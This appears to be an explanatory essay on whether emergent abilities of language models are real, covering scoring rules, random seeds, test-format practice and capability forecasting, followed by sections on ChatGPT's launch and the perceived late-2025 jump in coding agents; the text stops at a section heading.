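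A standard example of an emergent ability is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that the version with 6 billion parameters (weights) got 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers have since attributed such jumps to the scoring rule, to luck in training, and to how much practice a model has had with the test's format.

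### The original curves

Wei and colleagues mostly gathered results that others had published. They plotted eight tasks across five model families and listed many more, with the model size at which each ability appeared. They measured training compute in arithmetic operations.

| Task | Model family | Parameters when scores first beat chance | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
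| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Researchers disagree even about where a jump occurs. Wei and colleagues say three-digit addition emerges in the 13-billion-parameter model, but Krakauer and colleagues describe that model's 8% score as a slight improvement and place the sudden rise at 175 billion parameters.

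The largest GPT-3 model failed at Word in Context, the last row of the table. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, which kept the same general design, beat chance once Google made it large enough. The GPT-3 developers' explanation was reasonable in 2020, and nobody could have refuted it without building a much bigger model.

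Wei and colleagues were more careful about predictability than many people who cite them. They wrote that the same ability can appear at different model sizes. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggested better training data as one possible reason.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) also raises the possibility that scoring rules create some of the jumps. A rule that accepts only a perfect answer could make steady improvement look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei et al. found that the probability given to correct answers rose with model size even among models too small to beat chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option. The explanation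 also didn't let them predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

### Five right tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the remark about scoring into a full explanation. (Rylan Schaeffer is not the Schaeffer who wrote about Go programs.) Their argument starts from a scaling law for a model's average error on each token, the word or fragment of a word that it predicts at each step. For a model with N parameters:

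error(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

The error here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The probability of getting one token right is therefore

p = exp(−error(N))

which rises smoothly as N grows. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the scoring rule, called exact match, gives credit only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

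exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

A more lenient scoring rule counts the wrong tokens. If each of an answer's L tokens is correct with probability p, the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, the same models look very different under this rule and the stricter one.

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
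| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The average answer has one fewer mistake in each successive row, but exact-match accuracy rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On a 100-question test, a model in the top row has a 78% chance of getting no questions right, so a researcher would probably record a score of zero and conclude that the model can't do the task.

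The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's addition look less abrupt. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. Per doubling of model size, that is a gain of roughly 20 points between the first two models and 13 between the last two, so by this measure progress slowed. The digits are not really independent, since one wrong carry can spoil the next, so these figures are only a rough guide. The graph also has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so it cannot show whether the ability arrived suddenly or built up gradually in that range.

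Schaeffer and his colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump became a smooth improvement when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers instead of requiring an exact match. With exact-match scoring and a much larger test, even the smallest models scored above chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified by hand in BIG-Bench appeared under all-or-nothing scoring rules, either exact match or multiple choice. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those rules. In a more direct test, the paper rescored the answers of Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability a model gives to each option, and the jumps disappeared.

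Some experiments used image networks, which no one had credited with emergent abilities. One family of networks learned to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks.

These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to produce a jump, but they don't show that scoring rules produce every jump. The paper claims no more than this, and its limitations section warns readers not to conclude that language models cannot have emergent abilities. But in an article published by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer gave a shorter version that spreads more easily, saying the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

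Wiblin's point about thresholds also counts against the word "mirage". An accountant has no use for a total with only four of its five digits correct, so exact match may be the right measure for that use. Schaeffer and his colleagues concede that the best measure may depend on what people want.

### Jumps that remain

The derivation of p^L assumes that p rises smoothly, but sometimes it does not. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exams in Chinese. They plotted the scores against the models' average prediction error instead of their size. Accuracy stayed at chance until the error fell below a certain level, and then it rose.

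Du and colleagues found the same turning point when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer or with the Brier score. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has a Brier score of (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and scores began to improve on 0.75 only after the error fell below the same level. Using the Brier score had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results on BIG-Bench, so whether a continuous measure smooths a curve seems to depend on the task and the models.

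*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergent abilities but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous measures, in errors on single examples, and in models' internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, broke from their trends at the same time.

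Much of this evidence comes from watching a single model change as it trains, while Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. If every model in a family suddenly learns a skill at some point during training, the finished models will show no jump between sizes. Sudden learning is therefore good evidence that neural networks can change abruptly, but it doesn't establish that GPT-3's ability to add did.

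*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows that averaging easy and hard questions into one score can also create an apparent threshold. It recommends that anyone claiming emergence use a continuous score, separate questions by difficulty, vary the prompts, and look for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump.

### Luck in training

Most graphs of emergence show one trained model at each size. But training also depends on a random number, called a seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* what would happen if researchers trained the same model many times with different seeds.

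One of their experiments also used addition. They trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, some models could handle the longer sums and others failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs (those above 20% accuracy) mostly rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

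A made-up example shows how this produces a jump on a graph. Suppose a lab trains one model at each of five sizes, and the chance of success rises evenly with size, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The lab has about a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch, where every model below some size fails and every model from that size up succeeds. The switch could come at any model from the second to the fifth. A second lab using the same method with different seeds might report a different threshold, and both labs would probably describe a sudden change at a particular size.

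Zhao and colleagues found a real threshold, but at a smaller model size than a typical graph would suggest. No one-layer model could generalise to longer sums, however wide it was. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, but most runs succeeded only once the models were larger still. A researcher with one run per size would have overestimated how large a model needs to be to generalise.

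Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest error on any token in the answer, and the results still fell into two clusters, so the scoring rule alone did not produce them.

They then moved to larger models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Because training such models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, they reset part of each model to random values 80 times and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style questions. When these questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above chance, which is 25%. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about chance or better. The larger model did that well at 10%.

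A score near zero on a four-option test is far worse than guessing. The models in the lower group were failing to answer in the required format. At least part of the apparent jump in knowledge therefore came from learning to reply with one of the options.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked inside the models for the cause of this luck in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026). A transformer contains many attention heads, components that determine which earlier parts of the text the model draws on at each step. The team used Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size.

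One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did, and on average larger models learned it earlier. In each case the probability of the correct number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same point in training, certain attention heads began attending to the relevant earlier numbers.

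To test whether the heads were the cause, the team took the last copy of a model that could not do the task and gave it the attention patterns of the next copy, which could. Transplanting the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the ability. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the team chose the heads that had the greatest effect on the example being tested. In a separate experiment with an artificial task, a model that otherwise improved in a series of sudden jumps learned smoothly and almost immediately when it was given the correct attention pattern from the start.

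Together, the two studies explain how steady growth in model size could produce sudden gains in ability. Larger models are more likely to learn the right pattern and tend to learn it sooner, but in any single run they learn it suddenly or not at all. The weak point of this explanation is that the largest GPT-3 model has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the study, and nobody has trained it 200 times to measure how often it learns to add.

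### Practice at the test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines "training on the test task", in which developers train a model on material that resembles the test, such as other multiple-choice questions. Many developers do this openly, and it differs from training on the test questions themselves, which would be cheating.

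Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than earlier ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. The gap between old and new models shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

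They checked this in two ways. First, they gave the extra training only to older models, which recreated the gap, at 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Second, they rewrote the questions from two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in MMLU's format. Newer models had no advantage on the original questions, but on the rewritten ones their advantage was about as large as on MMLU. Practice at multiple choice would explain this result, while memorised test questions would not.

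Extra practice also made emergence fade. The more practice the models had, the smaller the size at which their scores began to rise above chance, and the closer the results came to a steady trend. Extra practice had this effect on MMLU, where changing the scoring rule had not been enough. This finding also fits the Qwen experiment, in which models with too little practice could not produce a valid answer.

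One objection is that extra training may create the ability instead of revealing it. This is a serious worry for GSM8K, because a model could learn a good deal of mathematics from 600,000 worked problems. It is less serious for MMLU, because questions from other benchmarks are unlikely to contain much of the law, history and science that MMLU covers. A small model that improves sharply after training on them had probably learned some of the answers beforehand.

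### From explanation to prediction

All of these explanations came after the jumps they explain. Whether anyone could have used them beforehand is a separate question, and GPT-3's addition allows a simple check. We can take the curve from Schaeffer's derivation, fit it to the scores of the two smaller models, and extend it to the largest:

−ln(accuracy) = k · N^α

from 1% at 6 billion and 8% at 13 billion: α ≈ −0.78

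predicted accuracy at 175 billion: about 72%

The real score was 80%, so the curve predicts most of the jump. But we chose the curve knowing the answer, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can always fit two points perfectly. If the smallest model had scored 2% instead of 1%, the prediction would have been 56%. The check shows that the small models' scores contained a usable warning, but not that a forecaster in 2020 would have known which curve to trust.

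Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), also led by Rylan Schaeffer, identified a reason: a forecaster must predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, as well as that of the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the best wrong answer 0.10, with the rest spread over other words. A larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.40. The probability of the right answer has risen in line with the trend, but the model now chooses the wrong one.

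The team followed individual questions across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a set of science questions, the raw score for the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% once the team compared the correct answer with the other options, and accuracy followed compute even less closely. The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the earlier paper, did not restore the predictability, so a measure can smooth out a jump without making future performance predictable.

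Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often such predictions work, using an earlier study that had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved in the regular way that the usual formula assumes. Some of the other 61% showed breakthroughs that might be called emergent. On the rest, scores got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a pattern, or had no trend.

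Whether a task followed a regular trend also depended on the experiment. A second study had also included ten of the tasks, and three of them followed different trends there. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which had used a different number of answer options. The 39% figure is therefore specific to one set of experiments, and Lourie and his colleagues allow that better methods may raise it.

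Some of the irregularity may come from poor tuning of small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate. They could not see a scaling law for the average error when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but with 256 they could fit an accurate one. They also rely on an earlier finding that models with the same average error, trained on the same data, have the same abilities. That finding helps a developer compare designs, but it doesn't show what those abilities will be.

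Prediction has improved since. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast the scores of other models. It predicts the rest of a training run from the first 20%. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard formula, and it also did better on kinds of models it was not trained on.

Many of these scores vary little, so an error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. On MMLU, guessing the average score of past models gave an error of 3.9 points. The standard formula was only slightly better at 3.6, and the new method's error was 2.0. The new method also needs scores from early in the training run it is predicting. It is therefore useful for deciding whether to continue training, but it doesn't test whether anyone can predict an ability in a model much larger than any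 that exists.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the best scores that developers can reach with a given amount of training compute. They used thousands of models from one period to draw a boundary that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it against models from the next period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the boundary.

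The later models could not influence the boundary, but each period after the first lasted only three months, and the comparison covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used. The results support short-term forecasts of what developers will achieve with familiar compute budgets. They provide little evidence about the case Wei and colleagues had in mind, a model larger than any before it.

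### Which explanation fits which case

The scoring rule is the best-supported explanation for the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores. The answers are several tokens long, the jump disappears when researchers count wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, and the small models score above zero on a large enough test. The gap in model size between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters also makes the curve look steeper. The scoring rule probably also explains the jumps on many other tasks that require a long and perfect answer.

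All-or-nothing scoring explains the jump on MMLU much less well, because each answer is a single choice and a turning point remained under continuous measures. Practice with the multiple-choice format explains more of it. Random seeds and attention patterns best explain jumps in the small models where researchers have observed them directly, on tasks such as repeating a sequence or adding longer numbers than in training. It is unknown whether they also explain jumps in the largest models. These causes can also operate together. For example, a model might need a lucky training run to learn the multiple-choice format, and an all-or-nothing score would then exaggerate the improvement.

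Saying that "emergence was a mirage" therefore applies a good explanation of some jumps to all of them. It also suggests that smooth progress is predictable, which the work on multiple-choice tests contradicts.

The claim that abilities appear without warning is overstated. In several of the best-known cases, smaller models showed early signs, such as a few correct sums, a rising probability for the right answer, or a sharp improvement after a little practice, but the tests were often not sensitive enough to detect them. The claim is more plausible for abilities that nobody has thought to test, since researchers can't measure partial progress on a task that doesn't exist yet. Wei and colleagues made this point in 2022, writing that we probably don't know the full range of tasks that language models can perform. In the same paper, they identified dozens of BIG-Bench tasks that the largest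 models still could not do as prime candidates for future emergence.

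## ChatGPT, coding agents and the reading of wide use as a leap in ability

A popular product, like a strict scoring rule, can make steady progress look like a leap. ChatGPT, launched on 30 November 2022, became famous within days, although it scored about as well on standard tests as models that OpenAI already sold. The coding agents of November 2025 are harder to judge, because tests at the time showed modest gains but experienced programmers later described an enormous improvement.

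### The models behind ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 and sold access to it through an API, which let programmers use the model in their own software. In January 2022 it added InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. OpenAI finished training the GPT-3.5 models early that year, then made ChatGPT by training one of them further on conversations.

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and reported using the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies for use in RLHF.

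OpenAI finished training the model underlying ChatGPT less than a year before the launch, but people soon described the technology as old. The Decoder's launch report, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, named GPT-3, a 2020 model, in its title. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, reported that some OpenAI employees had thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring.

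It was not new to programmers, though. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. He called ChatGPT "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously". Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference, but that ChatGPT was easier to use and better at working out what people wanted.

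Researchers outside OpenAI, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested this in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023). They compared six OpenAI models on 21 sets of language tasks. In one task, a model had to judge what a reviewer thought of one feature of a laptop or restaurant. The table shows the results for four of the models, given no worked examples.

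| Model | How OpenAI made it | Laptop reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3, trained to follow instructions | 85% | 89% |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5, trained to follow instructions | 86% | 91% |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 improved with RLHF | 84% | 89% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 adapted for chat | 86% | 91% |

Adding RLHF left most scores about the same and lowered them on two kinds of task. The chat model did about as well as text-davinci-003 on most tasks and worse on three. This supports Schulman's remark, but the tasks are short reading and labelling exercises. None requires a model to hold a conversation, write an essay or repair a program, so ChatGPT may have improved in ways they could not measure.

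OpenAI's launch post contains an example of such an improvement. When a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to America in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506. OpenAI chose the example, but the difference in behaviour is real and matters to anyone asking questions.

The original GPT-3 was much harder to use than any of the models in the table. When Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts, GPT-3 often failed to give a usable answer. Most of ChatGPT's first users had probably never tried a language model from OpenAI, so they saw two years of gradual improvement all at once and understandably thought AI had just leapt ahead.

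### What OpenAI expected

Only a few of the records usually quoted about ChatGPT's success were written before it succeeded. In its launch post, OpenAI offered a free "research preview" to gather feedback and warned that the model gave plausible but wrong answers and was often too wordy. Altman's announcement the same day, which Willison (2025) reproduces, was also cautious.

The better-known phrase "low-key research preview" does not appear in the launch post. According to the Atlantic passage that Willison (2023) quotes, the phrase immediately became a joke inside OpenAI, and employees printed it on laptop stickers. The staff bets described in the same passage were made around the time of the launch, but the passage was published a year later and relies on one employee's account.

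In early 2023, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kahn (2023) in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that he had not known whether releasing ChatGPT would work, and told Forbes that nobody at the company had been "that enamored by it". By contrast, Fortune (2022) published its review nine days after the launch, when the chatbot already had more than a million users but its lasting success was still uncertain.

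| Date | Record | Was the success known? |
|---|---|---|
| Around the launch | Staff bet on first-week users, with a highest guess of 100,000 | Apparently not, but the bets became public only later |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a free research preview | No |
| 30 November 2022 | Altman calls it an early demo with many limitations | No |
| Early December 2022 | Brockman announces a million users within five days | This is the first sign of it |
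| 9 December 2022 | Fortune praises its simple, uncluttered answers | Partly |
| January 2023 | Altman says he had expected about a tenth of the hype | Yes |
| January and February 2023 | Brockman recalls his and his colleagues' doubts | Yes |
| March 2023 | Leike, Schulman and Fedus describe their surprise | Yes |

The later accounts agree that the success was a surprise, but they differ on whether there had been signs of it. Brockman told Kahn that early testers had not taken to the chatbot as OpenAI had hoped, because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. Just over five weeks later, Schulman told Heaven that testers had liked it, and Fedus said the private test had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy it. The three may have been thinking of different testers, or success may have made the encouraging signs easier to remember.

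The company's actions are better evidence of its expectations than its staff's recollections. According to The Verge, users in Japan overwhelmed the servers within hours of the launch. A company that expected a million users in five days would probably have arranged more computing power. Nick Turley, who ran the product, said he would not have released it just before a holiday week if he had known how big it would be, but that is easy to say afterwards.

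OpenAI's staff may have guessed badly because they knew the technology so well. Roose reports that working with the newest systems every day had made some employees worse at judging what would impress people, and Sandhini Agarwal told Heaven much the same. Their low guesses are therefore evidence about how well experts judge what the public will like, but provide little evidence about whether experts can predict what a model will be able to do.

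### More users and an unreleased model

Even the number of users is uncertain. A study by the bank UBS described in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Sets Record For Fastest-Growing User Base* estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and about 13 million different visitors a day. Two people familiar with the figures told Roose that it had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. The daily figures cannot both be right for the same period, because 13 million visitors would make at least 13 million visits.

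Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered the lower total of 30 million users in two months much more reliable. The higher one came from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Even the lower total was extraordinary, since Instagram had taken nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

Using these numbers to date an advance in ability would give the wrong month and the wrong model. GPT-3.5, the underlying model, was finished by early 2022. According to Roose, its much stronger successor, GPT-4, was nearly ready by mid-November, and OpenAI had planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. Executives decided to release a chatbot with the older model first, partly because they feared that a rival would release one before them.

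For most of 2022, AI models improved while public use stayed flat, so outsiders who judged AI by the products around them had little reason to think it was advancing.

### Why ChatGPT spread

People have credited ChatGPT's success to RLHF, the chat window, free access and good timing. The model's raw ability is unlikely to have triggered it, since programmers had already been able to use much the same model for most of a year. Leike told Heaven that the team did not understand what was driving the popularity and that he would love to know.

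Heaven called RLHF the chatbot's "secret sauce". Its share of the credit matters partly because researchers still argue over whether inventing it sped up AI. Customers had hardly had a chance to try RLHF before ChatGPT, so its earlier commercial failure is weaker evidence against Heaven's view than it seems. InstructGPT was already on sale and never became a craze, but Ye and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation, list text-davinci-001 and 002 as products of a simpler method, in which the model imitates answers that people wrote or rated highly. The first model on their list with full reinforcement learning is text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released only days before ChatGPT. AIwire (2022) reported on 6 December that ChatGPT was based on that model.

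There is good evidence from the time that the chat window helped make ChatGPT popular. Fortune's reviewer wrote that ChatGPT could not "out-Google Google", but that people might sometimes prefer its simple way of giving an answer. A chat window was not enough by itself, however. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest, according to The Verge. That was a demonstration, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened if the audience could have used the chatbot at home.

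Free access was not enough to make a chatbot popular either. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot to the public a few months before ChatGPT, and it flopped. BlenderBot used a different model, so its failure can't show whether ChatGPT would have succeeded if people had had to pay for it, but it does suggest that people wanted more than a free chatbot.

Timing is the hardest cause to assess. Forbes reported that image generators such as Stable Diffusion had already excited people about AI that autumn, and that this was one reason OpenAI changed its mind about the launch. ChatGPT also came out during NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, where it became the main topic of conversation. Both facts suggest that the public was ready, but a writer could have found similar facts to explain a success in almost any month.

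The effects of these causes probably multiplied. Suppose that a free chat window leads 50 times as many people to try a model, and that RLHF makes each of them four times as likely to return. Together they produce 200 times as many regular users. There would be 98% fewer regular users without the window and 75% fewer without RLHF. These shares add up to more than 100%, so neither is the sole cause.

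An experiment could separate some of these effects. OpenAI could have given some visitors the RLHF model and others the version before RLHF, offered half of each group a chat window and the other half a plain text-completion box, and charged some of them. Comparing how many people came back would show what made the product worth using.

It would not fully explain the craze, because people also learned about ChatGPT from one another. Schulman remembered Twitter filling up with screenshots of it. The early testers had not known what to ask, and the screenshots may have given later users ideas. To measure the effect of people learning from one another, an experiment would have to give different versions to whole cities or countries. Logs from the first weeks might show whether new users copied requests they had seen online, but OpenAI has not published them.

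### A review that found no clear difference

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, write code, run it and fix the errors, with little supervision. The best known in late 2025 were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On 24 November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which it called the best model in the world for coding.

Willison (2025) reviewed the model the same day in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. He had used a preview version over the weekend to rework one of his software projects, and it had done most of the work on changes to 39 files. His access ran out on Sunday evening with several jobs unfinished, so he switched back to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's model from September, and carried on at the same pace.

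Willison thought Opus 4.5 was clearly an excellent model, but he could not say with confidence that his tasks had revealed a meaningful difference between the two models. He blamed himself for this. He used to keep a list of jobs just beyond the reach of the best models, but he had not replaced them as models solved them.

Six weeks later, on 4 January, Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 "in November represent an inflection point". He thought the models had improved only incrementally but had crossed an invisible line beyond which many harder coding problems became possible. In May, Willison (2026) wrote in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that coding agents had gone from often working to mostly working, so programmers could rely on them every day without spending most of their time fixing silly mistakes. He credited the change to most of a year spent training models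 on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and acknowledged that it had taken a while to become clear.

Others gave similar accounts, several of which Willison (2026) collected on his blog. The writer and programmer Paul Ford said Claude Code had suddenly become much better in November. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, called Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than models from a few months before. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in February that coding agents had basically started working in December.

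These accounts are valuable because they come from experienced programmers describing their own work. But people who write about AI in public are not a random sample of programmers, and all of these accounts came after the idea of a turning point had begun to spread. Willison's review is also only one person's experience. Many other early users were enthusiastic about Opus 4.5 within days, so his doubts don't show that nobody noticed an improvement at the time.

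### Checking the dates

The January account wrongly includes GPT-5.2 in the November change, though OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025. The May account leaves it out and names four November releases: GPT-5.1 on the 12th, Gemini 3 on the 18th, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 19th and Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Willison also says there that the best model changed five times, but the sequence he gives, starting with Sonnet 4.5, has five models and therefore four changes.

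The mistake about GPT-5.2's release date had already spread. On 1 May, *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) stated that OpenAI had released the model in November, and quoted Willison's line about the invisible threshold. Fowler is a respected writer on software, and a reader who found the same date in two places might well take it as confirmed.

The error is small, but it hides uncertainty about when the change happened. Karpathy's December date would fit the release of GPT-5.2, or the weeks in which he tried the new models seriously. "November" suggests a single event, but the dates also fit several releases over about a month, with the news spreading gradually.

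Willison also tags his review of Opus 4.5 "november-2025-inflection", along with a post about GPT-5.1 in which he thought its drawings of pelicans on bicycles looked worse than its predecessor's. The tag makes posts from that period easy to find, but a reader who sees only the list could think Willison recognized the turning point when he wrote the review. In fact, he had been unable to detect one.

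### The margins at release

Companies quoted SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, more than any other coding benchmark. Kanchwala (2025), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*, gives Anthropic's figures of 80.9% for Opus 4.5, 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 3.7 points higher than Sonnet 4.5, which means it failed about one-sixth fewer tasks.

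The independent scores on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page show a larger gap of six points, 77% to 71% for Sonnet 4.5, the September model. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, Opus 4.5 scored 152 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 148. Gemini 3 Pro, released six days before Opus 4.5, scored 153, so by that measure Opus 4.5 was not the best model available when it came out.

The price changed more than the scores did. Opus 4.5 cost a third as much as the previous Opus model for the same amount of text. According to Anthropic's figures in *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, it could also match Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified while producing 76% less text, if users chose a medium setting for effort. Opus charged $25 for each million tokens it produced and Sonnet charged $15, so the cost of the output needed for the same score fell to about 40% of what it had been:

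0.24 × (25 / 15) = 0.40

A programmer could therefore give an agent more than twice as much work for the same money, even if the new model was no better. Cheaper work is a real improvement, but someone looking back on how much more they got done that winter could easily mistake it for greater ability.

### The length of tasks

Like AISI, the research organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time they take a person. Its tasks are mostly in software and research. Its main figure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

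METR (2026) at first put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes and Sonnet 4.5 at 122, which looks like a large jump for two months. But the gap depended on the details of the test, and it shrank both when METR changed the software it used to run the models and when it added new tasks.

| Tasks and software | Earlier model | Opus 4.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, old software | Sonnet 4.5: 122 minutes | 289 minutes | 2.4 |
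| Old tasks, new software | Sonnet 4.5: 164 minutes | 270 minutes | 1.6 |
| Old tasks, old software | GPT-5: 138 minutes | 289 minutes | 2.1 |
| New tasks, new software | GPT-5: 214 minutes | 320 minutes | 1.5 |

GPT-5, released on 7 August, is the better starting point for measuring a discontinuity, because it had a longer time horizon than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 followed 109 days later. On the old tasks, its gain over GPT-5 was 1.07 doublings. METR's estimate of the doubling time on those tasks was 196 days over the whole period since 2019 and 109 days since the start of 2024, so

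with the long trend: 1.07 × 196 − 109 ≈ 100 days early

with the recent trend: 1.07 × 109 − 109 ≈ 7 days early

On the new tasks, the gain was only 0.58 doublings. Opus 4.5 was therefore about 5 days early by the long trend and 58 days late by the recent one, which had steepened to a doubling every 89 days. Overall, the estimates range from two months late to just over three months early. This comparison shows little sign of an unusual jump, but it doesn't test a forecast, because METR fitted the trends to data that included recent models.

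The individual estimates are also very imprecise. For Opus 4.5, the original 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty. In a note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the main authors said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He trusted the long-run rate of progress much more than the result for any one model.

### How a small gain could matter so much

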